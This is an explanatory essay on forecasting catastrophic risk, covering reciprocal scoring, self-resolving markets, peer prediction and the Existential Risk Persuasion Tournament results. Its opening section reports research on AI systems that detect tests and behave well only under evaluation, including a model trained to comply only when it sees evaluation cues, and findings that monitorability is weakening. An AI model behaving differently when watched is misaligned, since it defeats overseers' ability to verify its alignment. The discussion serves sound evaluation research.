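More time doesn't help if the new evidence misleads everyone. For example, experts might try to judge whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. A misaligned system might recognise tests and behave well only during them. If the experts then concluded that it was aligned, a forecaster who had predicted their conclusion would get a perfect score even though the conclusion was false.

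How much weak tests distort a forecast of expert belief depends on whether the experts allow for the weakness. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system is misaligned, and that the tests catch 60% of misaligned systems and never flag an aligned one. Out of 100 such systems, 30 are misaligned. The tests catch 18 of these, and the other 12 pass along with the 70 aligned ones. An expert who knows how often the tests fail will put the chance of misalignment at 12/82, or about 15%, after a system passes. Her expected credence before testing is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.146, or 30%, which is correct. An expert who thinks the tests catch everything will say 0% after a pass. Her expected credence is only 18%, which is 12 points too low because she ignores the misaligned systems that pass.

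A forecaster who notices the mistake has no reason to reveal it, since she is paid for predicting what the experts will believe and does best by reporting 18%. If she were betting on how the system actually behaves, she could still hope to win when the failure was discovered.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows formally that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot establish that a system is aligned if the system can respond to signs of a test. A pass shows only that the system belongs to a group of possible systems that behave identically in the tests, some of which may behave differently elsewhere. To show that this can happen in practice, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when it didn't. Tests still catch failures, and these results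 don't show how common such systems are.

The problem seems to be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing of frontier systems. They write that alignment is not solved, and that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. More realistic tests may not fully solve the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test.

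However, experts know about this weakness and sometimes act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Experts who react like this are closer to the one who says 15% than to the one who says 0%. But the evaluator noticed the problem because the model stated its suspicion, and a model that had the same suspicion but did not state it might have passed.

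Survey organisers can make the experts' assumptions visible by asking how likely a misaligned system would be to pass the same tests. If most experts answer "almost impossible", a reader who disagrees can adjust the experts' credences. Neither this question nor any forecast of expert opinion can correct for a flaw that nobody has thought of.

### When experts read the forecasts

A published forecast can also change the opinion it predicts. Suppose AI researchers surveyed in 2031 would, on their own, put the risk of a catastrophe at 10%, but an organisation publishes a forecast that they will say 30%. If they weight that figure and their own view equally, the survey result will be 20%. The forecast will then look only 10 points too high, although it was 20 points above their independent opinion, because publishing it raised the survey result by 10 points.

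The error need not last. If forecasters next predict 20%, and the experts again give that figure half the weight, the second survey comes out at 15%, and later ones approach 10%. The error shrinks much more slowly if the experts rely heavily on the forecast. At a weight of 90%, the first two surveys come out at 28% and 26.2%. If the experts had no opinion of their own, each survey would repeat the forecast they had read.

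Some of this influence is desirable, since forecasters may know things that the experts don't. But a reader may mistake the survey for independent support for the forecast. A similar loop can form when forecasters treat their peers' changes of mind as evidence. The simplest precaution is to collect the experts' answers before showing them the forecast.

Forecasters can copy a published belief too, and the best data on this come from AI models. ForecastBench is a public leaderboard that compares AI models with human forecasters, partly on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Many of these questions take a long time to resolve. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) score each forecast on an unresolved question by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast of the previous day. Once the question resolves, they score the forecast again against the outcome.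 They say they use the interim score because crowd forecasts tend to move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

That reason is good shortly before the date but weaker years earlier. Suppose the crowd stays at 60%, one model copies it, and another forecasts 10%. While the question is open, the penalty is the squared difference from the crowd's forecast, which is 0 for the copier and 0.25 for the other model. If the event doesn't happen, scoring against the outcome raises the copier's penalty to 0.36 and lowers the other's to 0.01. For a question about 2100, most of today's forecasters would not live to see that correction.

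Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that several models copied the market forecasts in their prompts. The answers of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts. It matched the market exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the market was half a percentage point. The researchers concluded that scores obtained this way are weak evidence of a model's own ability. They point readers to a separate leaderboard for models that don't see market forecasts.

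Copying the market price is hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on market questions that had resolved by August 2026. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculated that copying the price shown with each question would score 70.93, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. Even when given the price, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1, less than if they had copied it, and without it they scored 51.5.

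The superforecasters scored 75.6 and an AI system called Cassi scored 76.6. They had also seen the market prices, and one superforecaster wrote that a market's 36% seemed about right. In a broader test of 527 entries, Dominus found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did demonstrably better. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest to doing so, but their lead over the market could be due to chance, given the number of entries tested. The comparison was somewhat harsh on the forecasters because it used prices from the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the prices shown.

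Dominus stresses that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it. Copying did well here because the prices predicted the real outcomes accurately. If organisers scored forecasts about 2100 only against the crowd, a copier would do just as well even if the crowd was badly wrong.

Organisers can discourage copying by collecting forecasts before they reveal the crowd's figure. This is easy with a new question but difficult with one that already has a public market, because people can look up the price. Bastani and colleagues expect more capable models to search for relevant markets without being told to, so leaving the price out of the prompt may not stop them from finding it.

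### When only survivors can answer

Experts can answer a survey only if they are alive. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 20%, including a 4% chance that it happens before the survey. Out of a thousand futures, humanity dies out before the survey in 40. The survey takes place in the other 960, and extinction follows by 2100 in 160 of them. If the experts are coherent and start from the same view as the forecaster, they should on average say 160/960, or 16.7%. Her best prediction of their answer is therefore 16.7%, although she believes the risk is 20%.

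This is consistent with the law of iterated expectations because the surviving experts' average answer leaves out the 40 futures in which nobody is left to answer. Some of these experts will have seen alarming evidence and say more than 20%, while others will say much less.

If *h* is the chance of extinction before the survey and *s* is the predicted average answer, the corrected total risk is *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*. In the example, this is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.167, or 20%. The size of the correction depends mostly on how much of the risk comes before the survey. If only half a percentage point of the 20% does, the experts should say 19.6% on average, and the correction hardly matters. If 10 points do, they should say 11.1%. A later survey gives experts more time to learn, but it also leaves out more of the risk.

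Catastrophes that leave some people alive can have a smaller effect of the same kind. Suppose the question is about any global catastrophe, with the same probabilities, and the organisers can still run the survey after half of the early catastrophes. The experts then answer in 980 futures. In 20 of these, the catastrophe has already happened and they say 100%. In another 160, it is still to come. Their average answer is 180/980, or 18.4%.

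To make the correction, organisers need an estimate of *h*. That estimate is a forecast of extinction, so scoring it against the outcome would reward people for saying zero. Organisers could use reciprocal scoring instead, but then the estimate may depend too much on what both teams have read.

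## Markets that pay on their own later forecasts

Reciprocal scoring compares two groups at the same moment, but organisers can instead compare each group with a later one that has seen more evidence. The simplest version is a chained forecast, which works like the chain of markets on GDP in 2100 but uses reports instead of prices. People in 2026 predict what probability forecasters in 2031 will report for a nuclear war by 2100, the forecasters in 2031 predict what will be reported in 2036, and so on.

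Such chains give too much weight to public information, and they can also accumulate small biases, even if the last group predicts the real outcome. With five-year steps, there are 15 reports between 2026 and 2096. Suppose each group reports one percentage point less than it expects, perhaps to avoid sounding alarmist, and earlier groups foresee this. The 2096 report is then one point too low, the 2091 report two points too low, and the 2026 report 15 points too low, so a 20% risk would appear as 5%.

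### Betting on the closing price

The law professor Michael Abramowicz proposed markets that are never checked against the real outcome in his book *Predictocracy* (2007), even though a chain of forecasts without a final check can settle on any number. In these self-resolving markets, the organiser stops trading at a moment the traders can't foresee and pays every contract its closing price. Someone who buys at 40 cents gains 15 cents if the market closes at 55, whatever the real outcome.

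Traders in such a market have to guess what other traders will do. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suggest that traders will answer the question honestly, because the question is the only thing that everyone in the market can be expected to notice. Each trader will take it at face value and assume that others are doing the same. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams also point to the stock market, where people earn money from later prices and still follow company profits. The comparison is imperfect, since shares also pay dividends.

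An experiment in July 2017 tested the idea with six participants, four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne. In each of ten rounds, three randomly chosen participants traded in an ordinary market and the other three in a self-resolving one. Both groups bet on the share of black balls in the same virtual urn. Participants saw the results of five draws, one a minute, and could bet up to 1,000 points. Trading stopped at a random moment one to two minutes after the last draw. The ordinary market paid according to the real share of black balls, and the self-resolving market according to its closing price. Everyone started with £10 and won or lost £1 for every 100 points.

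The closing prices of the self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary markets. Almost all of this difference came from the ninth round, when 28% of the balls were black. The self-resolving market closed at 24% and the ordinary one at 72%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. Prices were equally volatile in both kinds of market.

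Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that 20 markets are too few to show whether the two designs generally perform alike. But their experiment did show that people in a self-resolving market don't necessarily just guess what others will guess. Four of the six participants could clearly explain afterwards how the markets differed. One of those four said they couldn't see what else to do except bet on the draws and assume that others were doing so too. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability of drawing a black ball.

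An urn is also an easy case because participants kept getting new evidence and had no famous estimate of the answer to coordinate on. In a market on the risk of nuclear war, traders might coordinate on a well-known survey result as easily as on their own estimates of the risk.

Two other tests add little evidence. Lehmann reports that in a larger randomised trial Ahlstrom-Vij ran in 2020, again with urns, self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. But very few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have known that the markets differed. *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared three ways of paying traders without using the outcome. According to Lehmann, its 78 participants did slightly worse under all three than in an ordinary market. But none of the three groups beat chance on yes-or-no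 questions, so the participants may have had little knowledge for any market to collect.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market meant to get traders to talk as well as trade. A random draw picks the winning side, using the final price as the probability. If the final price is 70%, "yes" has a 70% chance of winning. The paper argues that traders can easily settle into sharing what they know in a chat and trading as if the truth would decide the winner. It bases this argument on data from a conventional market and describes it as not fully formalised.

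### The manipulation objection

Peter McCluskey reviewed Abramowicz's book on his blog, Bayesian Investor. In *Predictocracy (part 2)* (2008), he called the self-resolving markets "bizarre" and their vulnerability to manipulation a "probably fatal flaw". He explained the objection more fully in a later post, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024).

Suppose informed traders think an accident has a 20% chance of happening, and someone who wants it to seem more likely buys contracts until the price reaches 60 cents. In an ordinary market, an informed trader can sell for 60 cents a contract she values at 20 cents, then wait for the outcome. The manipulator is in effect paying her to correct the price. In a self-resolving market, she profits from selling only if the price falls before trading stops, so if she expects the manipulator to keep buying, she does better to buy too.

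Ordinary markets have proved quite resistant to manipulation. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams accept, though they did not test it, that self-resolving markets may not be, because the slightest sign of manipulation could destroy the convention of taking the question at face value.

### Paying against a better-informed forecaster

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), Srinivasan, Karger and Chen replaced the closing price with something harder to control. They revised the paper in 2025 and presented it at that year's ACM Conference on Economics and Computation.

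In one design, forecasters report one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with her private information, and states a probability. After every report, the market has the same fixed chance of ending, so nobody knows who will be last. The last *k* forecasters receive a flat fee, and each earlier forecaster is paid according to how much closer her report moved the forecast to the final one.

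If the previous forecast was *p*, hers is *q* and the reference is *r*, her payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The score behind this formula is *r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*), known as negative cross-entropy. If *r* were 1 or 0, this score would be the ordinary logarithmic rule for an event that did or didn't happen. Her payment is her score minus the score of the forecast before hers.

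Suppose a trader raises the forecast from 20% to 30%. If the market ends at 35%, she earns 0.35 × ln(0.30/0.20) + 0.65 × ln(0.70/0.80), which is 0.142 − 0.087, or about +0.055. If it ends at 20%, she gets 0.081 − 0.107, or about −0.026. She breaks even if it ends at 24.8%.

A forecaster earns the most on average by reporting the average of the final forecasts she thinks possible. If that average is 30%, reporting 30% earns her 0.028 on average, while reporting 40% earns 0.007. By the law of iterated expectations, this average equals her own credence if she reports honestly and expects later forecasters to believe her and reason well.

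### Why the reference has to come much later

A forecaster can also influence the reference, which gives her a reason to lie. Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate this with a market that starts at 50%. The first forecaster's private information could move her estimate to either 49% or 99%, and in this case it moves it to 49%. The second forecaster, who serves as the reference, has almost no other information. If the first reports 49%, the second reports about the same, and the first gets a cross-entropy score of −0.693. If she falsely reports 99%, the second believes her, and her score rises to about −0.055 because the score is higher when the two agree near certainty than when they agree near 50%.

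The remedy is to ensure that at least *k* forecasters report later, because their independent information will outweigh the false report. The paper gives an upper limit on how far a false report can move the expected final forecast from the liar's true credence, and this limit shrinks by a constant factor with each additional forecaster.

Suppose each forecaster's private information is a "yes" or "no" that is right with a known probability. To keep the gap below one percentage point, the formula requires 11 later forecasters if that probability is 90%, 45 if it is 70%, and 149 if it is 60%. These are worst-case figures, so fewer may be enough. But evidence about 2100 is probably weak, so long-range questions need the most later forecasters.

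A large *k* also means more flat fees. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest ending the market after each report with probability 1/(*T* + *k*), where *T* is roughly how many forecasters the organiser wants to pay by score. If *T* is 50 and *k* is 45, the market lasts 95 reports on average. Each forecaster then has a 38% chance of getting the flat fee, whatever she reports.

### What the proof guarantees

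Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else reports honestly and believes the reports they see. With a large enough *k*, any lie lowers the liar's expected payment. How large *k* must be depends on how finely people's private information varies, because finer information allows smaller lies. If the organiser doesn't know how finely it varies, the guarantee is approximate, and a liar can gain at most a small amount that the organiser chooses in advance.

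The proof assumes that forecasters start with the same beliefs and update them perfectly. It also assumes that each forecaster's information is at least slightly useful, never close to conclusive, and independent of everyone else's given the true answer. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers using the design to judge whether one claim is relevant to another, adds that traders must not care how the question turns out and that their forecasts must not affect the outcome. Both conditions are doubtful for a catastrophe, since traders would probably care whether it happened and a high forecast might lead governments to prevent it.

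Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose ten forecasters all rely on the same test, which is right 70% of the time, but each treats the result as new evidence. A positive result should move the forecast from 50% to 70%, but the tenth forecaster reports 99.98%. If the market ends there, the organiser will pay earlier forecasters for moving the forecast towards that mistaken figure.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the effort of doing research, because people in the model have their information from the start. Srinivasan and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

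### Other equilibria

Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium, because payments depend only on reports. If everyone repeats the same number regardless of what they know, nobody gains by deviating. Only the first scored forecaster can profit from this, since nobody after her changes the forecast. If she moves the market from 50% to 90% and everyone copies her, she earns 0.37. In reciprocal scoring, by contrast, a group that agrees on a lazy answer can collect the full prize.

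Forecasters could also all swap "yes" and "no", and their payments would be the same. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely in practice.

To pay people sooner, the organiser could score each forecast against the one a fixed number of places later. If that number is even, this allows a worse equilibrium, in which forecasters alternate between 0% and 100%. Each forecast then completely reverses the previous one and exactly matches its reference, so the formula gives each forecaster an infinite payment. Scoring everyone against the last report removes this problem and limits the organiser's total cost.

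### How far the newer design resists manipulation

In the newer design, each person reports only once, so a manipulator cannot keep trading until the market closes. McCluskey estimates that if *M* of *N* traders are manipulators, the chance that they distort the final rewards is *M*/*N*. With 5 manipulators among 100 traders, that is 5%.

Manipulation also becomes costly. Suppose a manipulator moves the forecast from 20% to 60%. If honest forecasters bring it back to 20% by the end, she loses 0.33. If an accomplice reports last and says 60%, she gains 0.38. She profits on average only if the chance of an accomplice reporting last is above about 47%.

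But *M*/*N* is only the chance that a manipulator reports last. Honest forecasters may also mistake the manipulators' earlier reports for real information, and several false reports can do more damage than one. *Carroll Mechanisms* describes the last trader as extremely powerful, and the design as probably hard to run without controlling who may take part. On an open website, one person could create many accounts.

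If the organiser knows *k* people she trusts, she can have them report last. An earlier scheme of this sort, by Graefe and Weinhardt, settles a long-term market using a separate market of experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams object that markets are most useful when nobody knows who the experts are.

The organiser can also keep some chance of paying on the real outcome. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule remains proper even when there is only a chance that anyone will apply it. McCluskey thinks it is reasonable to assume that traders are honest if there is even a very small chance that the real outcome will settle the market, and less reasonable if there is none.

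McCluskey thinks these markets are best suited to questions where evidence will improve but probably never be conclusive. His example is whether social media sites should have suppressed claims in spring 2020 that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. People know more about this now, so a 2020 market that paid forecasters for predicting today's view would have been useful. He thinks such a market might also help forecast whether AI will destroy humanity, though it would underweight scenarios in which people die before learning anything new.

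### Settling on evidence instead of belief

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market on evidence that the traders submit. Its main example is a market on which of two language models is better at a task. Traders can bet on a model, submit test questions with answers, or do both. Once traders have submitted a set number of questions, the organiser calculates the share each model answers correctly. A random draw then selects the winner, with better odds for the model with the higher share. If one model gets 80% and the other 60%, a moderate setting of the draw gives the better model an 88% chance of winning.

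The draw prevents a few questions from deciding the result, which limits what a trader can gain by holding back unfavourable ones. Hossain and colleagues prove that, whatever other traders do, it is close to optimal for a trader to submit all their evidence and report their true belief. This guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium, which depends on other traders being honest.

The design is harder to apply to questions about a catastrophe in 2100. It requires each piece of evidence to either support or refute each possible answer, and it counts every piece equally. This works for test questions, but a hundred weak arguments shouldn't outweigh one good experiment.

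### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, an older method that Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, needs neither a market nor a later group. It asks people for their own answer to a question and for a prediction of how others will answer. They score well if their prediction is accurate and if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose respondents collectively predict that 20% of them will say there will be a nuclear war by 2100, and 30% actually say so. Each "yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or +0.41, and each "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13.

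This can reward honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who expects a war usually predicts more "yes" answers than someone who doesn't, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

The method works with fixed categories and usually needs a large group, while a self-resolving market produces a single probability and lets people learn from earlier reports. Both have dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty. Lehmann adds that most experiments have not really tested the scoring, because researchers simply told participants that honest answers would earn the most. In one such experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when no money was at stake, while people who had to donate gave 44%. Among those told that honesty would earn the most, the figure was 47%.

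The results are less encouraging for long-range forecasts. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the method to collect experts' forecasts of energy prices. Lehmann points out that predicting a rise of 11–25% or of more than 50% in the price of oil in Australia would have scored well, but predicting a rise of 26–50% would have earned a negative score. A sensible measure of accuracy would not penalise the middle answer while rewarding those on both sides of it.

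### Peer prediction among language models

The 2023 design still needs testing, which Srinivasan and colleagues call the most important next step. The urn experiments instead used the simpler rule of paying on the closing price. Much recent work on related methods uses language models, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating language models. The idea is that a truthful, informative answer helps predict what others will answer, so an evaluator can reward it without knowing the truth. The paper reports that the method is effective and resists deception. This is evidence that comparing answers can work when the evaluator is weaker than the models, but the paper doesn't test a market whose forecasters see and respond to one another's reports.

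Language models may also make the same mistakes. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses several models as judges and assumes that their reports are independent given the truth, on the grounds that the judges run and process their inputs separately. That prevents them from copying one another, but models trained on similar text can still share a false belief.

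Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree 68% of the time, and a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time, but the vote is right only 80% of the time. Rewarding agreement would therefore favour the worse panel. Organisers can check for shared errors by counting how often two judges are both wrong on questions with known answers. This would happen 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with identical errors.

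## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: does skill at predicting others show who is right about extinction?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, tested the method of predicting other people's forecasts on the subject it was meant for. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and specialists how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2100, and what they thought the other participants would say. Those who best predicted the others' answers were less worried about extinction.

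### How the tournament worked

The organisers recruited 169 people: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts typically worked on these risks in university departments, research labs or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). By the end, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts had dropped out, leaving 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. Some accounts swap the two starting group sizes, but only the order given here fits these dropout figures.

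The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for at least three hours of work a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on how engaged and accurate a participant was.

The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and then worked in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, they could read what other teams had written and revise their forecasts again. There were 59 questions, many of which covered several dates.

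The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, awarded once those dates had passed, and bonuses for written arguments that persuaded others. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earned more if they correctly predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say.

In the 2021 experiments, forecasters gave a single number, so someone who disagreed with the other team had to choose between reporting her own view and reporting theirs. Tournament participants gave both their own forecast and a prediction of what others would say. A participant could put the risk of extinction at 20% and predict that the typical superforecaster would say 1%, without being penalized for her own answer. Karger and colleagues had proposed this pairing, which they called "shadowing", in their 2022 report. They expected participants to wonder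 why they had to answer what looked like the same question twice.

The arrangement removed the reason to hide an unusual opinion. It also meant that participants earned nothing directly for their own estimates for 2100, however careful those were.

### What the two groups thought

The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, and defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Most of the medians for 2100 listed below appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) and the discussion under it.

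| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalled the figures for AI extinction as 6% and 1%, but those are the medians for all causes combined.

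Experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratios between their estimates were similar. Experts' estimates of the probability of extinction were about eight times as high as superforecasters' for AI and about seven times as high for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. So part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile humanity is or how to handle very small probabilities, rather than about AI in particular.

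Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. In the institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it. Karger says researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

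Months of paid argument barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result can embarrass them for decades. Several participants blamed the format. One commented below the announcement that his teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, that by then he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that the team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

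The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority. Half of the experts then dropped out, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

### The best predictors of others were less worried

The institute uses the term "intersubjective accuracy" for skill at predicting other people's forecasts. Participants who were better at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This was true among both superforecasters and experts.

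The forecasters with the best intersubjective scores gave much lower estimates of AI risk. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 0.38%, but the median among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters was 0.088%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median AI expert said 12%, while the best-scoring fifth of those experts said 3%, not far from the superforecasters' 2.13%. That fifth of the AI experts was a very small group, since even a fifth of all 80 experts is only 16 people.

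If skill at predicting others is a sign of good general judgment, a reader should move towards the lower figures. Someone who can work out what thoughtful people will conclude has probably understood the arguments on both sides, and may be good at weighing them. But two other explanations also fit the pattern, and neither implies that the lower figures are closer to the truth.

#### Closeness to the majority

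People often assume that others think as they do. If participants based their predictions of others partly on their own views, those with typical views would have scored well without any special insight. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found a sign that participants did this, since those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

This habit hurts some participants' scores more than others'. Suppose two participants both predict that the superforecasters' median for extinction will equal their own estimate. One says 0.1% and the other says 10%, so each is off by a factor of ten from the true median of 1%. Under a score based on squared distance, like the one in the 2021 experiments, the low guess misses by 0.9 percentage points and gets a penalty of 0.81, while the high guess misses by 9 points and gets a penalty of 81.

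The participant at 0.1% still scores better than the one at 10% when the experts' median of 6% is added as a second target. The first misses it by 5.9 points and the second by 4, so their total squared errors are about 36 and 97. Most answers are close to zero, so anyone far from them is almost certain to be above them. High estimates would therefore go with poor scores even if nobody in the tournament knew anything about extinction.

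The best superforecasters' figure of 0.088% was well below the superforecaster median of 0.38%, but this is weak evidence against the idea that being close to the majority helped participants score well. On a squared-distance score, a participant who predicted the lower figure would lose less than a tenth of a squared percentage point. The scores therefore provide little evidence about which side of the median is better.

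#### Knowledge of one's own group

Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters may have already known what each other would say, because they are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, and they spent a whole stage of the tournament in groups of their own.

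Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain the other half of the result, because it should have made experts better than superforecasters at predicting experts. Perhaps superforecasters have some general skill that made up for their unfamiliarity with experts. Or perhaps the experts didn't know one another's thinking well either, since a specialist in pandemics may never have met a specialist in nuclear strategy. Familiarity among superforecasters also doesn't explain why the best-scoring experts gave lower estimates than other experts, unless those experts were the ones who knew how superforecasters think.

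The organisers could partly separate these explanations by scoring each participant only on predictions of the group she doesn't belong to, and by comparing participants who hold the same view of the risk. If two participants both put the risk at 5% and one predicts the other group much better, their own opinions of the risk can't explain the difference. It is more important to test whether people who predict others well also predict events well.

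### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of 172 questions had resolved by the middle of 2025. The total of 172 presumably counts each date as a separate question. The resolved questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

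Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its bottom 3%.

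However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute points out that many questions favored these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule will also be correct about extinction for as long as humans survive.

The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

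#### Surprised by AI, disappointed by hydrogen

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The organisers closed the forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to the results AI later achieved on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

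| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters had. All four results came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as something closer to one observation, which favours the experts' picture of AI by a factor of perhaps two to four. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour that picture by about 65 to 1.

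Experts were, however, less accurate than superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on these two questions.

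Being wrong about the speed of AI progress also doesn't settle who is right about extinction. Among the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070, their median for human extinction by 2100 rose to 1%. The AI experts who answered went from 2% to 6%. These answers imply that even if the superforecasters became certain such AI was coming by 2070, their median would still be about a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement seems to be about what powerful AI would do, and AI's scores on mathematics tests are weak evidence about that.

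#### Accuracy and worry were unrelated

The institute then checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-run questions had given higher or lower estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant.

This result weakens the case for treating intersubjective accuracy as a sign of who is right about extinction. People who were better at predicting others tended to give lower risk estimates. If short-run accuracy is unrelated to those estimates, this link must come from whatever part of that skill is unrelated to short-run accuracy. That part could be closeness to the majority or knowledge of one's own group. It could also be a special talent for long-range questions, but nobody can yet observe such a talent.

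The argument is not conclusive, because 38 questions are a poor measure of skill. Suppose that forecasting skill has a correlation of −0.3 with risk estimates, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then half as large, or −0.15. In a sample of 169 people, chance often produces correlations nearly that large. A moderate relationship in either direction could therefore exist without showing up in these data.

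### Does predicting the crowd reveal skill elsewhere?

Outside questions about extinction, there is fairly good evidence for intersubjective measures, which are based on other people's forecasts. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill from over 20 papers and sorts them into five kinds, ranked roughly by how closely each goes with skill. Past accuracy comes first and intersubjective measures second, ahead of behavior on forecasting sites, psychological test results, and expertise.

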